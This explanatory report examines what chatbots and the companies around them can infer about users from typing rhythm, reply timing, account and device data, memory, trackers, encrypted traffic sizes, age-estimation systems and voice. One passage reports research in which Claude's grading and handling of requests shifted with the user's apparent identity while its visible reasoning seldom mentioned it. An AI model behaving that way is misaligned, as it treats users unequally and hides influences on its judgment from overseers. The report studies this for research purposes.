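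The benchmark's measure of this effect was between about 2% and 7% for seven of the eight systems, but over 40% on phones for the eighth. So typing contains some information about age and sex, and one system's scores reflected a good deal of it. Stragapede and colleagues nevertheless consider typing a "privacy-friendly" biometric, since a face reveals these traits at a glance. But the teams designed their systems to verify identity, and a system designed to guess age could do much better than these results suggest.

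The best system worked almost equally well for different groups. On computer keyboards, its accuracy was lowest for women aged 45 to 79 (94.4%) and highest for men aged 18 to 26 (96.8%). Most of the volunteers were native English speakers who had come to a website about typing, so the results may not hold for other people.

Health is even harder to infer from typing. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) refers to the neuroQWERTY project, which found timing patterns typical of biological movement control in the natural typing of 85 people. It is therefore reasonable to expect conditions that affect the hands to alter typing, but the finding doesn't show how often an observer could detect such a condition in a chatbot user.

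Condrey also lists childhood, old age, motor impairments, writing in a second language, stress and fatigue as causes of slow or uneven typing. Any of these could explain the same typing pattern, and several are so common that most slow typists won't have any particular rare condition. A change from someone's usual rhythm would be better evidence than slowness alone, but the password study shows that people's typing drifts within weeks anyway.

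### Mental effort

People also type differently when a task is harder. In *Typing Behavior in Human-LLM Interaction*, Schütz, Cherif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who used a language model for easy and hard tasks. On the hard tasks, participants pressed more keys, typed more slowly, paused more and reported a higher workload. Whether they used a phone or a computer made less difference.

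This is the most direct evidence about chatbot users, but it compares averages. Hard tasks can slow people down on average even if an observer often couldn't tell from one message whether its writer was struggling. Typing also didn't predict how useful people found the model's output, so it would be a poor way for a company to measure satisfaction.

Pauses are ambiguous too. According to *TypeShift* (2021), a pause can mean that the writer is working harder, for example to find a word, or concentrating more closely on the task. The writer may also have stopped to answer someone.

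An observer with key timings could often tell whether a user was composing a message or copying one out, though with many mistakes. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, reports that people composing a text tend to pause longer before difficult passages. The correlation between difficulty and delay is 0.35 to 0.55 for composing, but below 0.15 for copying a finished text. A simple classifier using seven timing measures separated genuine composition from copying and several kinds of faked typing with an AUC of 0.83. The data came from 4,971 writers, mostly university-educated adults writing academic texts on computers.

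### Delays between messages

A chatbot company can tell how long a user takes to reply without timing individual keystrokes, because its servers record when each message arrives. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users had made public through share links. The shared pages from ChatGPT and Grok included a time for nearly every message, so outsiders can sometimes study reply times on these two services too.

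After Yan and colleagues removed the longest 1% of delays, users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to reply to ChatGPT and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) to reply to Grok. Most of that time can't be reading, because the average ChatGPT reply in the collection was perhaps 900 words long, which most people can read in about four minutes. The rest includes thinking, typing, trying out the advice and doing unrelated things.

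On average, users took longer to respond to longer replies, up to about 4,000 to 6,000 characters. But the correlation between reply length and the delay that followed was only 0.034 for ChatGPT and 0.021 for Grok, so on a straight-line fit, length accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in delays or less. Yan and colleagues say the type of task, the time of day and the user's availability probably also affect the delay.

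This makes any single delay weak evidence about a person. If the writer of the skip message takes twenty minutes to answer a follow-up question, they may have found it confusing, or they may have been on the phone to the council or helping their mother. A long delay is common under all these explanations, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) note in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* that some designers of adaptive systems nevertheless use response time as a measure of engagement. They had three models score 213 measures of callers' states, each four times, on the same 15 call-center recordings. Only 31 measures met their standard for reliability. Those were voice calls and the models are no longer current, but the result is a reason to check whether a system that labels a user "disengaged" would give the same label again from the same data.

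Many delays together reveal more than a single one. Wang and colleagues linked chat sessions by the same person using the timing of exchanges, along with their content and style. Over months, message times also show when someone is usually awake, which can be a clue to their age.

### What reaches the model

In an ordinary text chat, the model receives only the finished message, without keystroke timings. It can see a typo the user left in, but not a first attempt they deleted or a long pause mid-sentence. It can also see that a message is long, which is one sign of a hard task in the study by Schütz and colleagues.

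The model usually receives no information about delays between messages either. Some systems supply the date or hour, but the model would need a time for each message to work out a delay. Without those times, it receives the same text whether the user replied after three seconds or three days.

A company could easily give a language model data on how its users type. For *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) built a chatbot that recorded 40 students' key presses while they asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. For each word, the software added text to GPT-4.1's prompt giving the average time keys were held down, the gaps between keys, the number of backspaces and the typing speed. The model also received ten earlier questions from the same student, with the student's own ratings of their expertise. It estimated how much the student knew about the subject of the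 new question, from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert).

The estimates differed from the students' own ratings by an average of 0.488 points when the model had only the words, 0.790 when it had only the timings, and 0.398 when it had both. Students typed technical terms faster and more evenly in subjects they knew well, so the timings added information that wasn't in the wording.

The timings were much less informative by themselves. About half the questions came from self-described novices, so always answering "novice" would give an average error of about 0.95. With typing alone, the model did only slightly better than that, and some of the gain may have come from the ten rated examples. Park and colleagues instead compare their method with random guessing, which has an average error of 1.6.

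A website can record key timings without special equipment. The site that collected the TypeNet data used a standard browser function to record them to the nearest millisecond. Key timings also have a commercial use in security. Acien and colleagues mention that Google had committed $7 million to TypingDNA, a company that verifies people by their typing. None of these studies checked whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini records typing rhythm, and none found a chatbot company using it to profile users. To find out, researchers would have to examine what each chatbot's page records and sends, as Jazlan and colleagues did for third-party trackers.

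A company that wants keystroke timings for a purpose other than identification could round them to make people harder to identify. Condrey proposes rounding to 5 milliseconds, which would preserve the long pauses that distinguish composing from copying. This may offer little protection, because in an earlier experiment that Condrey cites, rounding three times as coarse raised the equal error rate for identity checks by only 4.2%. Users can protect themselves more reliably by writing the message in another program and pasting it into the chat. The chatbot's page can detect the paste, but it can't time the typing.

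## What do account data and connection data add?

Pasting a message hides a person's typing rhythm, but the browser still sends an IP address, the time and a description of the device with the text. If the person has logged in, the company can link all of these to their account. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, time zones, countries and device types. It also uses personal data to estimate users' ages. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also mentions the user's internet provider or mobile operator, and advertising identifiers, which are codes that advertisers use to recognize a device.

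The table shows what each item can reveal and whether the model normally receives it.

| Item | What it can reveal | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Internet provider or employer's network, and a rough location | Not the address itself, but sometimes a city or region worked out from it |
| Time zone | A band of possible countries | In some products |
| Language setting | Often the user's first language | Not normally |
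| Device and browser | Operating system, a hint of income, and whether the same device has visited before | Not normally, though ChatGPT's software included them in 2025 |
| Account name | Identity, and often sex and family background | Sometimes |
| Email address | Identity, and often an employer or university | Not normally in a chat, but Claude Code includes it |
| Cookies (small files that websites store in the browser) | Which visits came from the same browser | Not normally |
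| Stored memory | Anything from the user's earlier chats | Yes, when memory is on and seems relevant |

Some of these items can settle questions that the wording leaves open. The errors in the message from Edinburgh fitted German and Polish speakers equally well, but a phone set to Polish would make a Polish speaker far more likely. A work email address often contains a name and an employer, so an observer who sees one doesn't need stylometry to identify the writer. OpenAI says that if someone signs up with an employer's email address, it may tell the employer that the account exists.

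Location reaches the model mainly through web search. If someone asks ChatGPT for good restaurants "near me", the software can estimate from the IP address that they are in San Francisco and search for "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI may send that query to an outside search company, without the IP address or any account information. If ChatGPT's memory includes that the user is vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco", and the search company then receives a detail the user didn't mention in the question. A VPN, which routes traffic through another network, can make the IP address point to the wrong city, but a home town stored in memory can still influence the results.

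According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, Claude may use a city or region taken from the user's IP address for local searches. Users can turn this off, which changes what the model receives, but they can't stop Anthropic from using the IP address to work out their country or region for security and to enforce its terms.

### How memory builds a profile

Memory can give the model more information than any other item in the table. When OpenAI launched it in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later the company added a background process that searches many past chats for details that might be useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, announces a more capable version that remembers things without users having to ask.

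A program reads the stored chats and writes a summary, which it revises over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". When the user later asks something, the software looks for relevant parts of this material and adds them to the context window. The model then reads them as it reads any other text.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for take-out places that are still open, and ChatGPT starts looking around Portola Valley, a small town in California, though nothing in the question indicates the town. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, so a profile may include things other people have written to the user.

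Weak clues from separate chats can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of a chatbot's users care for a relative, and that a carer is ten times as likely as anyone else to send the message about the skip. That message raises the probability that the writer is a carer from 5% to 34%. A month later the same person asks how to help someone out of a bath, and then whether a pay rise would affect Carer's Allowance, a British benefit. If carers are 5 and 8 times as likely as other users to ask those questions, respectively, after allowing for overlap with the earlier clues, the probability rises to 72% and then 95%.

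A model can often infer little about a user from a single conversation, as Kimi K2.6's results showed. Memory of earlier conversations gives the model some of the advantage that otherwise only the company would have. A summary isn't equivalent to the whole history, though, because it keeps facts and subjects but loses most of the spelling and phrasing.

A summary can also present a probable inference as a fact. If a model receives the note "User cares for her disabled mother" months later, nothing in the note indicates whether the user said so or the software inferred it. Summaries can preserve mistakes too, so someone who once asked for a cover letter for a fictional marketer could keep getting advice about a marketing career.

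*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. But 84% came directly from what the user had said, so most of the memories recorded disclosures rather than inferences. OpenAI has since changed how memory works, so the proportions may now be different.

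The summary that Willison extracted from ChatGPT in May 2025 put different kinds of information side by side. It gave his home town and noted that he had mentioned it explicitly, and in which months. It also said that he "frequently cross-validates information" and is particularly fond of pelicans. It included usage data that he had never typed, such as his iPhone model and the number of his last 121 messages rated as good interactions (30) and bad ones (nine). ChatGPT may have printed some of these details inexactly, but OpenAI's current help page confirms that ChatGPT may use the account name when it can refer to past chats.

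Users can see only part of their profile. OpenAI provides a memory summary that they can read and correct, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

Claude also carries context from past chats into new ones, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*. The feature is on by default for consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a separate setting for sensitive topics and some things Claude doesn't store even when it is on, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Such a rule is hard to apply to inferences, because a note that someone can only take jobs with visa sponsorship reveals much of their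 immigration status without naming it.

### When metadata looks like insight

Metadata can make a model seem much better at recognizing people from their writing than it is. In Desai and colleagues' early trial with Claude Code, the model quoted the account holder's email address, so the researchers could see where the name came from. If it had given the same name but cited the author's dry humor and frequent semicolons, it would have seemed to identify the author from writing style.

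According to *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, the version of Claude Code they used puts the account's email address in the context window whenever someone logs in with an Anthropic account instead of paying through the API. A coding tool can also find a name elsewhere, such as in personal files or the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Turning off memory doesn't remove any of this information.

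A model can also connect such details with what it learned in training. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the details of famous people as if each were the user, and asked it about them. Given a name and a professional background, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of them. When it had only an email address, its answers were less certain about who the user was. An email address could therefore give the model a name and also lead it to recall that person's subjects and style, which it could use to construct a convincing explanation.

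Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably catch this. In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude 280 different user identities and measured how it graded answers, judged its own abilities and handled borderline requests. The identities of famous AI researchers shifted the results slightly on average, but Claude explicitly mentioned a recognizable user in its visible reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Researchers can see only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions. The experiments didn't test whether Claude could identify authors, so they don't show how often an email address produces a false success at that task.

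A better check is to keep the text the same and change the account. If a model names Jane when the text comes from Jane's account and Tom when it comes from Tom's, it is getting the name from the account. Piper did a version of this by using a friend's computer and then the API. A temporary chat may not be enough, because ChatGPT's can draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting.

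### What trackers receive

Third-party trackers can learn what someone asked a chatbot without using a language model if the chatbot's page sends them the words. Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and searched the browser's traffic for the prompt, the account details and anything derived from them. Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini did send its page title, which contained words from the prompt, to Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count that as third-party sharing because Google owns both.

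Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent a prompt about a pregnancy test and readable parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records pages for the site's owner. The recordings also contained the user's name and email address, because the page displayed them, so anyone with access to a recording could see who had asked the question.

Most of the sharing was less direct. Fifteen chatbots sent out the chat's web address or another identifier, which lets the recipient recognize the conversation again but doesn't contain it. Claude's page sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which provides its customer-support window. It also sent the page title, which included a keyword from the prompt. Perplexity and SeaArt sent advertising companies a *hashed* email address, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. A company that receives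 the same code from a shoe shop and a chatbot can tell that they share a customer.

The study recorded what the pages sent but not what the recipients did with it. It used one prompt per session and ran in Chrome, which, unlike Safari and Firefox, did not block trackers, so Safari and Firefox users may be less exposed.

Seven of the chatbots offered private chats. In these, Jazlan and colleagues found no conversation text, chat identifiers, names or email addresses going to any third party. They counted 13 connections between a chatbot and an outside domain in private chats, compared with 178 in normal chats, but the second count covers all 20 chatbots, not just the seven with a private mode. The three chatbots that sent readable conversations to Clarity had no private mode.

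The recordings of private sessions also began only when the private chat did, so they miss anything sent earlier. Claude's normal chat page sends a name and email address to Intercom as it loads. Someone who opens that page first may already have revealed to Intercom that they use Claude, though not what they go on to ask. The company running the chatbot still receives the private chat. OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them longer for safety or legal reasons.

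### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone watching the network can sometimes work out a chat's topic because chatbots usually send a reply in pieces while the model is still producing it. The pieces are often single *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Encryption scrambles the letters but leaves the length almost unchanged:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + a constant

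If the constant is 30 bytes and the watcher sees pieces of 33, 39 and 32 bytes, the original pieces were 3, 9 and 2 bytes long. Replies to similar questions tend to use similar words in a similar order, so they produce similar sequences of sizes. The time gaps between pieces provide further clues.

Microsoft's Whisper Leak study tested whether a program could use these patterns to pick out one topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers hadn't seen.

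For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. They scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), perhaps because these services put more tokens in each packet. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the leak comes from how a service delivers its replies, so a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

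The researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a watcher could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. The test was too small to support that precision, because it could easily have missed a false alarm rate of one in 11,716. At that rate, among a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, the watcher would correctly flag between 5 and 20 and wrongly flag about 85. Each test conversation was also a single question, whereas real chats move between subjects.

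Still, a state agency might accept a list of 100 people that includes 20 it is looking for. An internet provider already knows which customer is using the connection, so it may lack only the topic. Microsoft also cites earlier attacks that recover other information. One uses token lengths to reconstruct plausible wording for the reply. Another uses total response time to guess the language of a translation, since some languages need more tokens than others.

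Microsoft tested three fixes a service can use: adding filler of random length to each piece, sending several tokens together, and mixing in dummy packets. Each made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped them completely. Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing and worked with them on initial countermeasures. Sending the whole reply at once would hide the sequence of sizes, but users would have to wait for the model to finish before reading anything, and a watcher could still see roughly how long the reply was.

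## How do chatbot companies estimate users' ages?

Several chatbot companies use conversation topics, hours of use and account details to guess whether a user is under 18. This is the clearest case of attribute inference in products that people use every day. A wrong guess can switch on content filters or close an account. The companies make the guess with a separate program, and the model that answers the messages may play no part in it.

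The simplest way to find out someone's age is *self-declaration*, in which the service asks for a date of birth and accepts the answer. In *age estimation*, the service infers the age from other evidence. In *age verification*, the user proves it, for example with a passport. Kroeber-Riel (2025), a Google vice president, argues in *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* that services should reserve verification for a few risky cases, such as adult content and alcohol sales.

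### Signals, restrictions and appeals

OpenAI began rolling out age estimation for ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Our approach to age prediction*, it listed the signals used at the time as the age of the account, the hours when someone is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics of the chats. None of these signals is enough by itself. An account that is inactive during school hours and used for algebra in the evening may well belong to a pupil, but it could also belong to a teacher or a parent who helps with homework.

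The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. It can also change over time, so OpenAI may move someone's account to ChatGPT for Teens after they have used the adult version for months. ChatGPT for Teens, announced in August 2026, is a set of features and restrictions that limits things like graphic violence, romantic role-play and content about extreme dieting.

The table compares ChatGPT's system with those for Claude and for Google accounts.

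| | ChatGPT | Claude | Google accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals the company names | Topics, hours and patterns of use, account age, stated age | A stated age under 18; other signs that Anthropic doesn't specify | Kinds of searches and YouTube videos, account age, payment methods |
| What happens if the user seems under 18 | Teen restrictions apply, but the account stays active | Anthropic disables the account | Filters and limits apply to search, video, apps and advertising |
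| How an adult can appeal | Selfie, identity document or both, through the company Persona | Selfie, identity document or digital ID app, through the company Yoti | Identity document, selfie or credit card, depending on the region |

Anthropic requires users to confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up for Claude. In December 2025 it said that its classifiers flagged users who gave an age under 18 in conversation, and that it was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs. By May 2026, the company was disabling accounts based on "indicators of minor activity", according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. The document doesn't name those indicators, so users can't tell whether Anthropic considers when they use Claude, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In some US states, Anthropic also receives users' ages from Apple's and Google's app stores. If the store has the wrong age, the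 user has to correct it there.

Google estimates age for the whole account, so the evidence can come from products other than its chatbot, Gemini. According to *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025), the signals include the kinds of information someone has searched for and the categories of videos they have watched on YouTube. Google may also consider how long the account has existed and whether it has a form of payment attached. If Google isn't confident that the user is old enough, it applies the restrictions. An adult with a new account, little activity and no bank card may therefore get a teenager's settings because Google has too little evidence.

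Google's help pages on age and on signing in to Gemini don't explain whether the company's estimate of a user's age changes Gemini's answers. According to Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*, people can use some features without signing in, and then there is no account history from which to estimate their age.

Meta looks for different evidence on its social networks. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google to begin using age assurance tech to identify underage accounts* (2026), Meta's software searches for context clues such as birthday celebrations, and the company said in May 2026 that it would also scan photos and videos for visual signs of age. A birthday post can come close to stating an age, so it is much stronger evidence than the time of day someone is active. But these methods are for social media accounts, and they don't show how Meta estimates the ages of people who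 use its chatbot.

### How often the estimates are wrong

OpenAI's help page acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate, and neither do Anthropic's and Google's help pages. The best-known figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Sherwood News, that OpenAI's system for ChatGPT had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, the number cited by The Decoder, that rate would put about 12 million minors in the adult version.

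The figure became public because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it. Neither account of the report explains how OpenAI measured the 12% or how much chat history the system had for each user, and neither says how often the system mistook adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up with teen restrictions, but complaints can't show how common such mistakes are.

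An independent test produced a much worse result than 12%. The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families. Its testers registered ChatGPT accounts as adults, then acted like young teenagers when using them. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on topics like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode.

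The testers then repeatedly told the chatbot they were 13. The chatbot took this into account in its replies, at one point writing, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The accounts still stayed in the adult version. The model had the user's age in its context window, but the company's separate system either didn't receive it or didn't act on it. OpenAI lists "stated age" among its signals, but if that means the date of birth given at sign-up, it would have counted as evidence that these users were adults.

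This test can't provide an error rate. The testers were posing as children, so their hours and habits may have resembled an adult's. A week may also have been too short. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that another safety feature, which alerts parents to dangerous chats, worked only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Ordinary chats may also reveal age slowly, since Llama 3.3 typically needed 70% of a person's ChatGPT history before its guess was right and stayed right.

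Both results could therefore be accurate. A system might eventually recognize 88% of minors and still leave nearly all of them in the adult version for their first week. Parents and regulators would need to know what share of minors the system has found after a day, a week and a month, and what share of adults it has wrongly restricted at each point, to judge how well it protects children.

### What a flag means

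Even a fairly accurate system will mistake many adults for minors, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, and its system flags 88% of minors and 5% of adults. The 88% matches the figure reported for ChatGPT, and the 5% is invented for this example. The system would miss 12 minors and flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

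A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.05 = 17.6, so it raises the odds that a user is a minor from 1:9 to about 2:1. The table shows how the result changes if fewer users are minors, or if the company requires stronger evidence before flagging anyone. The rates for adults are invented in every row, and the rate for minors is also invented in the last row.

| Of 1,000 users | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Share of flagged users who are minors |
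|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minors; catches 88%, wrongly flags 5% of adults | 88 | 45 | 12 | 66% |
| 20 minors; catches 88%, wrongly flags 5% of adults | about 18 | 49 | about 2 | 26% |
| 100 minors; catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% of adults | 60 | 9 | 40 | 87% |

The second row could resemble an adults-only service whose rules discourage most minors from signing up. Three-quarters of the people such a service flagged would be adults. In the third row, the company is more cautious about flagging users, so it would wrongly flag far fewer adults but miss more than three times as many minors as in the first row.

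How cautious a company should be depends on what happens after it flags a user as a minor. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) distinguishes services that give minors safer default settings from those that block them entirely. An adult flagged by mistake can keep using ChatGPT with some content restricted, but on Claude they lose access to their account, including its chats and memory, until they pass a check. The same error rate therefore does more harm on Claude. Minors also have less reason to evade safer settings than a ban, as long as the settings don't spoil the service for them.

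The adults in the second column probably aren't a random sample. The published signals suggest that new users, students and people who ask about children's homework are more likely to be flagged than a lawyer who has had an account for five years. Shared family accounts are another problem, because the company estimates one age per account even though people of different ages may be using it.

### Child safety and privacy

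Child-safety groups want companies to look beyond the date of birth a user enters, because a child can enter a false one. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Fowler wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before anyone can use ChatGPT. He also wants the company to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work, which would make age checks more important, since OpenAI would have to identify and block every teenager who claimed to be an adult.

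The benefit of detecting a teenager also depends on how good the teen version is. When the institute repeated its tests after ChatGPT for Teens launched, the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play. But it named a hotline in 23% of its replies to prompts that clinical reviewers thought required a crisis resource, down from 33% in the earlier tests.

The main privacy objection is that a company has to profile everyone to find a minority. In the first example above, it analyzes the habits of 900 adults to find 88 minors. Google replies that its system collects no new information. This is true of the inputs, but the age estimate is itself new information about the user, inferred from searches and videos that people chose for other reasons. OpenAI users can email the company to object or, if the option is available to them, stop the predictions by verifying their age, which requires giving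 Persona a selfie or an identity document.

Adults the system misjudges face the same demand. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticizes OpenAI for calling its selfie check fast and simple but not plainly calling it biometric. The chatbot companies limit the data they receive. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Yoti deletes its copy as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the person passed.

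SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a policy, due to start on July 8, that might require a user to provide a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic said this would give users of a small number of flagged accounts a way to appeal. Persona handles these checks too, and some users had already criticized how long it keeps data.

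A selfie check can also fail, because it too infers age, this time from a face. It is probably least reliable for people close to 18, whose chats may also be hard to tell from a teenager's. In May 2026 a Claude user wrote in *Help with age verification* (2026), a thread on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, that Anthropic had paused their account because it believed the account belonged to a child. The user said that the selfie check kept failing to determine their age and that the appeal link would expire after 28 days. This is one person's report, and nobody has confirmed their age, but a check that requires a well-framed photograph could be harder for someone who can't see the screen.

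Verifying everybody's age would avoid the profiling, but many more people would have to prove who they are. In the first example, all 900 adults would need to provide proof, compared with at most 45 under estimation. Kroeber-Riel objects that universal checks would weaken privacy and exclude people who have no identity documents. Google has a commercial interest in this argument because it already holds the data that estimation needs, but universal checks would still exclude people without documents. Italy has gone further than most countries towards compulsory checks, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains how people there who missed the deadline can recover their deactivated accounts.

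A service can reduce both problems by asking for proof of age only when someone wants something unsuitable for children. Google does this in Europe, where an adult it hasn't recognized as one can use its ordinary services with restrictions and needs to verify their age only to see mature content. The same approach would suit a chatbot with an adult mode. Estimation that misses 12% of minors might be acceptable for deciding who gets milder default settings, but not as the only barrier between children and erotic content.

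## What does a voice give away?

If the person with the skip outside had spoken the same message instead of typing it, the recording might also have contained a Yorkshire accent, a tired voice and an older woman calling from the next room. How much of this reaches the model depends on which of two designs the chatbot uses.

### Transcripts and sound

In a *cascade*, one program transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third program reads the reply aloud, so the language model receives only text.

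In the other design, an *audio language model* takes in the sound directly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, describe the usual steps. Software slides a short window along the recording and measures the sound at each position. For a recording of length T, a window of length W and a step of length H,

number of measurements = ⌊(T − W) / H⌋ + 1

If each measurement window lasts 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, one second of speech gives 98 sets of measurements. An encoder converts these into vectors of the same size as the model's text vectors, and the model processes both together.

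| Cue | Cascade | Audio language model |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | Yes |
| Pitch and tone of voice | No | Yes |
| Accent | Only through dialect words and transcription errors | Yes |
| Breathing, slurring, a shaky voice | No | Yes |
| Pauses | At most as punctuation | Yes |
| Background noise | Only if the transcriber picks up other people's words | Yes |

A cascade even removes some clues that typed text would contain. The transcription software chooses between "neighbours" and "neighbors" and puts the apostrophe in "can't", so the model can infer little about the user from the spelling.

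The company receives the recording in both designs. It could run a separate classifier on the sound and add a note such as "the speaker is a child" to the text model's context window. Researchers used such classifiers to label speakers' age, sex and accent in the speech collection *SPARC* (2026).

An audio model can also lose a cue from its input. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which information about how someone was speaking was present in a model's early layers but faded in the middle layers, which concentrate on the words.

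### Which traits can audio models detect?

*HearSay* tested 13 models on eight traits, using 22,064 clips of real speech. Most of the speakers came from public lecture videos, and the labels came from their published biographies. *VoxSafeBench* reused some of these clips and added new speech that was mostly synthetic. With synthetic speech, the researchers could change one property of a voice, such as its accent, while keeping the words the same.

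The table gives the best result from any model. Picking the best of 8 or 13 models flatters the technology a little.

| Trait | Test | Random guessing | Best model | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | *HearSay* | 50% | 96% | not given |
| Native or non-native accent | *VoxSafeBench* | 50% | 90% | 98.5% |
| Child, middle-aged or older | *VoxSafeBench* | 33% | 76% | 95% |
| Health | *HearSay* | 50% | 49.6% | not given |
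| Education | *HearSay* | 25% | 58% | not given |
| Income | *HearSay* | 33% | 61% | not given |
| Social status | *HearSay* | 33% | 47% | not given |
| Weight | *HearSay* | 25% | 44% | not given |

A voice carries strong acoustic cues to sex and accent, since men's voices are usually lower and an accent is itself a pattern of sounds. Age also changes the voice, but less distinctly. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) tested dedicated classifiers using several recordings of each speaker. The classifiers scored 0.99 on sex, compared with 0.55 for weighted random guessing. They scored about 0.74 on accent, compared with 0.39 for guessing, and about 0.84 on age, compared with 0.71. Profession was harder to infer, with a score just under 0.6, compared with 0.42.

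A combination of such traits can single someone out. In that study, 31.9% of the speakers had a unique profile based on the classifiers' guesses, compared with 38.9% based on their true traits. A unique profile can still be wrong, so 31.9% is not the share of speakers an observer could find.

Models are worse than people at recognizing emotion in a voice. When *VoxSafeBench* asked whether a speaker sounded angry or neutral, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, detected the anger 64% of the time and human listeners 91%. One model scored 6% on this two-way question, which suggests that nearly every clip was angry and that the model kept answering "neutral". The 64% therefore doesn't show how often Gemini would call a calm person angry.

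None of the models in either study did better than chance at judging health. The clips were coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds, labeled "healthy" or "ill", so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could detect a particular illness from ordinary speech. Slurring is easier to detect. GPT-4o-Audio recognized 93% of the slurred voices in *VoxSafeBench* as sounding drunk, although stroke and some neurological conditions also cause slurring.

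The income scores are weak evidence that models can infer income from a voice. The second-best model, MERaLION, scored 52%, but *HearSay* reports that the distribution of its answers barely changed when the audio was empty. If the sound made no difference, MERaLION could reach 52% only if about half the clips had the same income label. Always choosing that label would then score about 50% instead of 33%, and the best model's 61% would be a modest gain. *HearSay* doesn't report this baseline, but it describes its categories as well balanced, which is hard to reconcile with MERaLION's score.

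The models also seem to rely on stereotypes, judging by their explanations. One model inferred a bachelor's degree partly from "a clear, standard American accent with precise articulation". Another guessed that a speaker had a high school education because the voice was youthful, informal and "somewhat unrefined". Both answers were right, but the same reasoning would underestimate the education of a professor with a strong regional accent.

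*HearSay* also tries to show that the models relied on the voice and not on what the speaker said. When models received only transcripts, their accuracy fell below random guessing, but a model without useful evidence should score about as well as random guessing. The lower score suggests that the models often declined to answer, which counted as an error. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that the models also used the words, which can reveal a lot about, for example, a lecturer's education.

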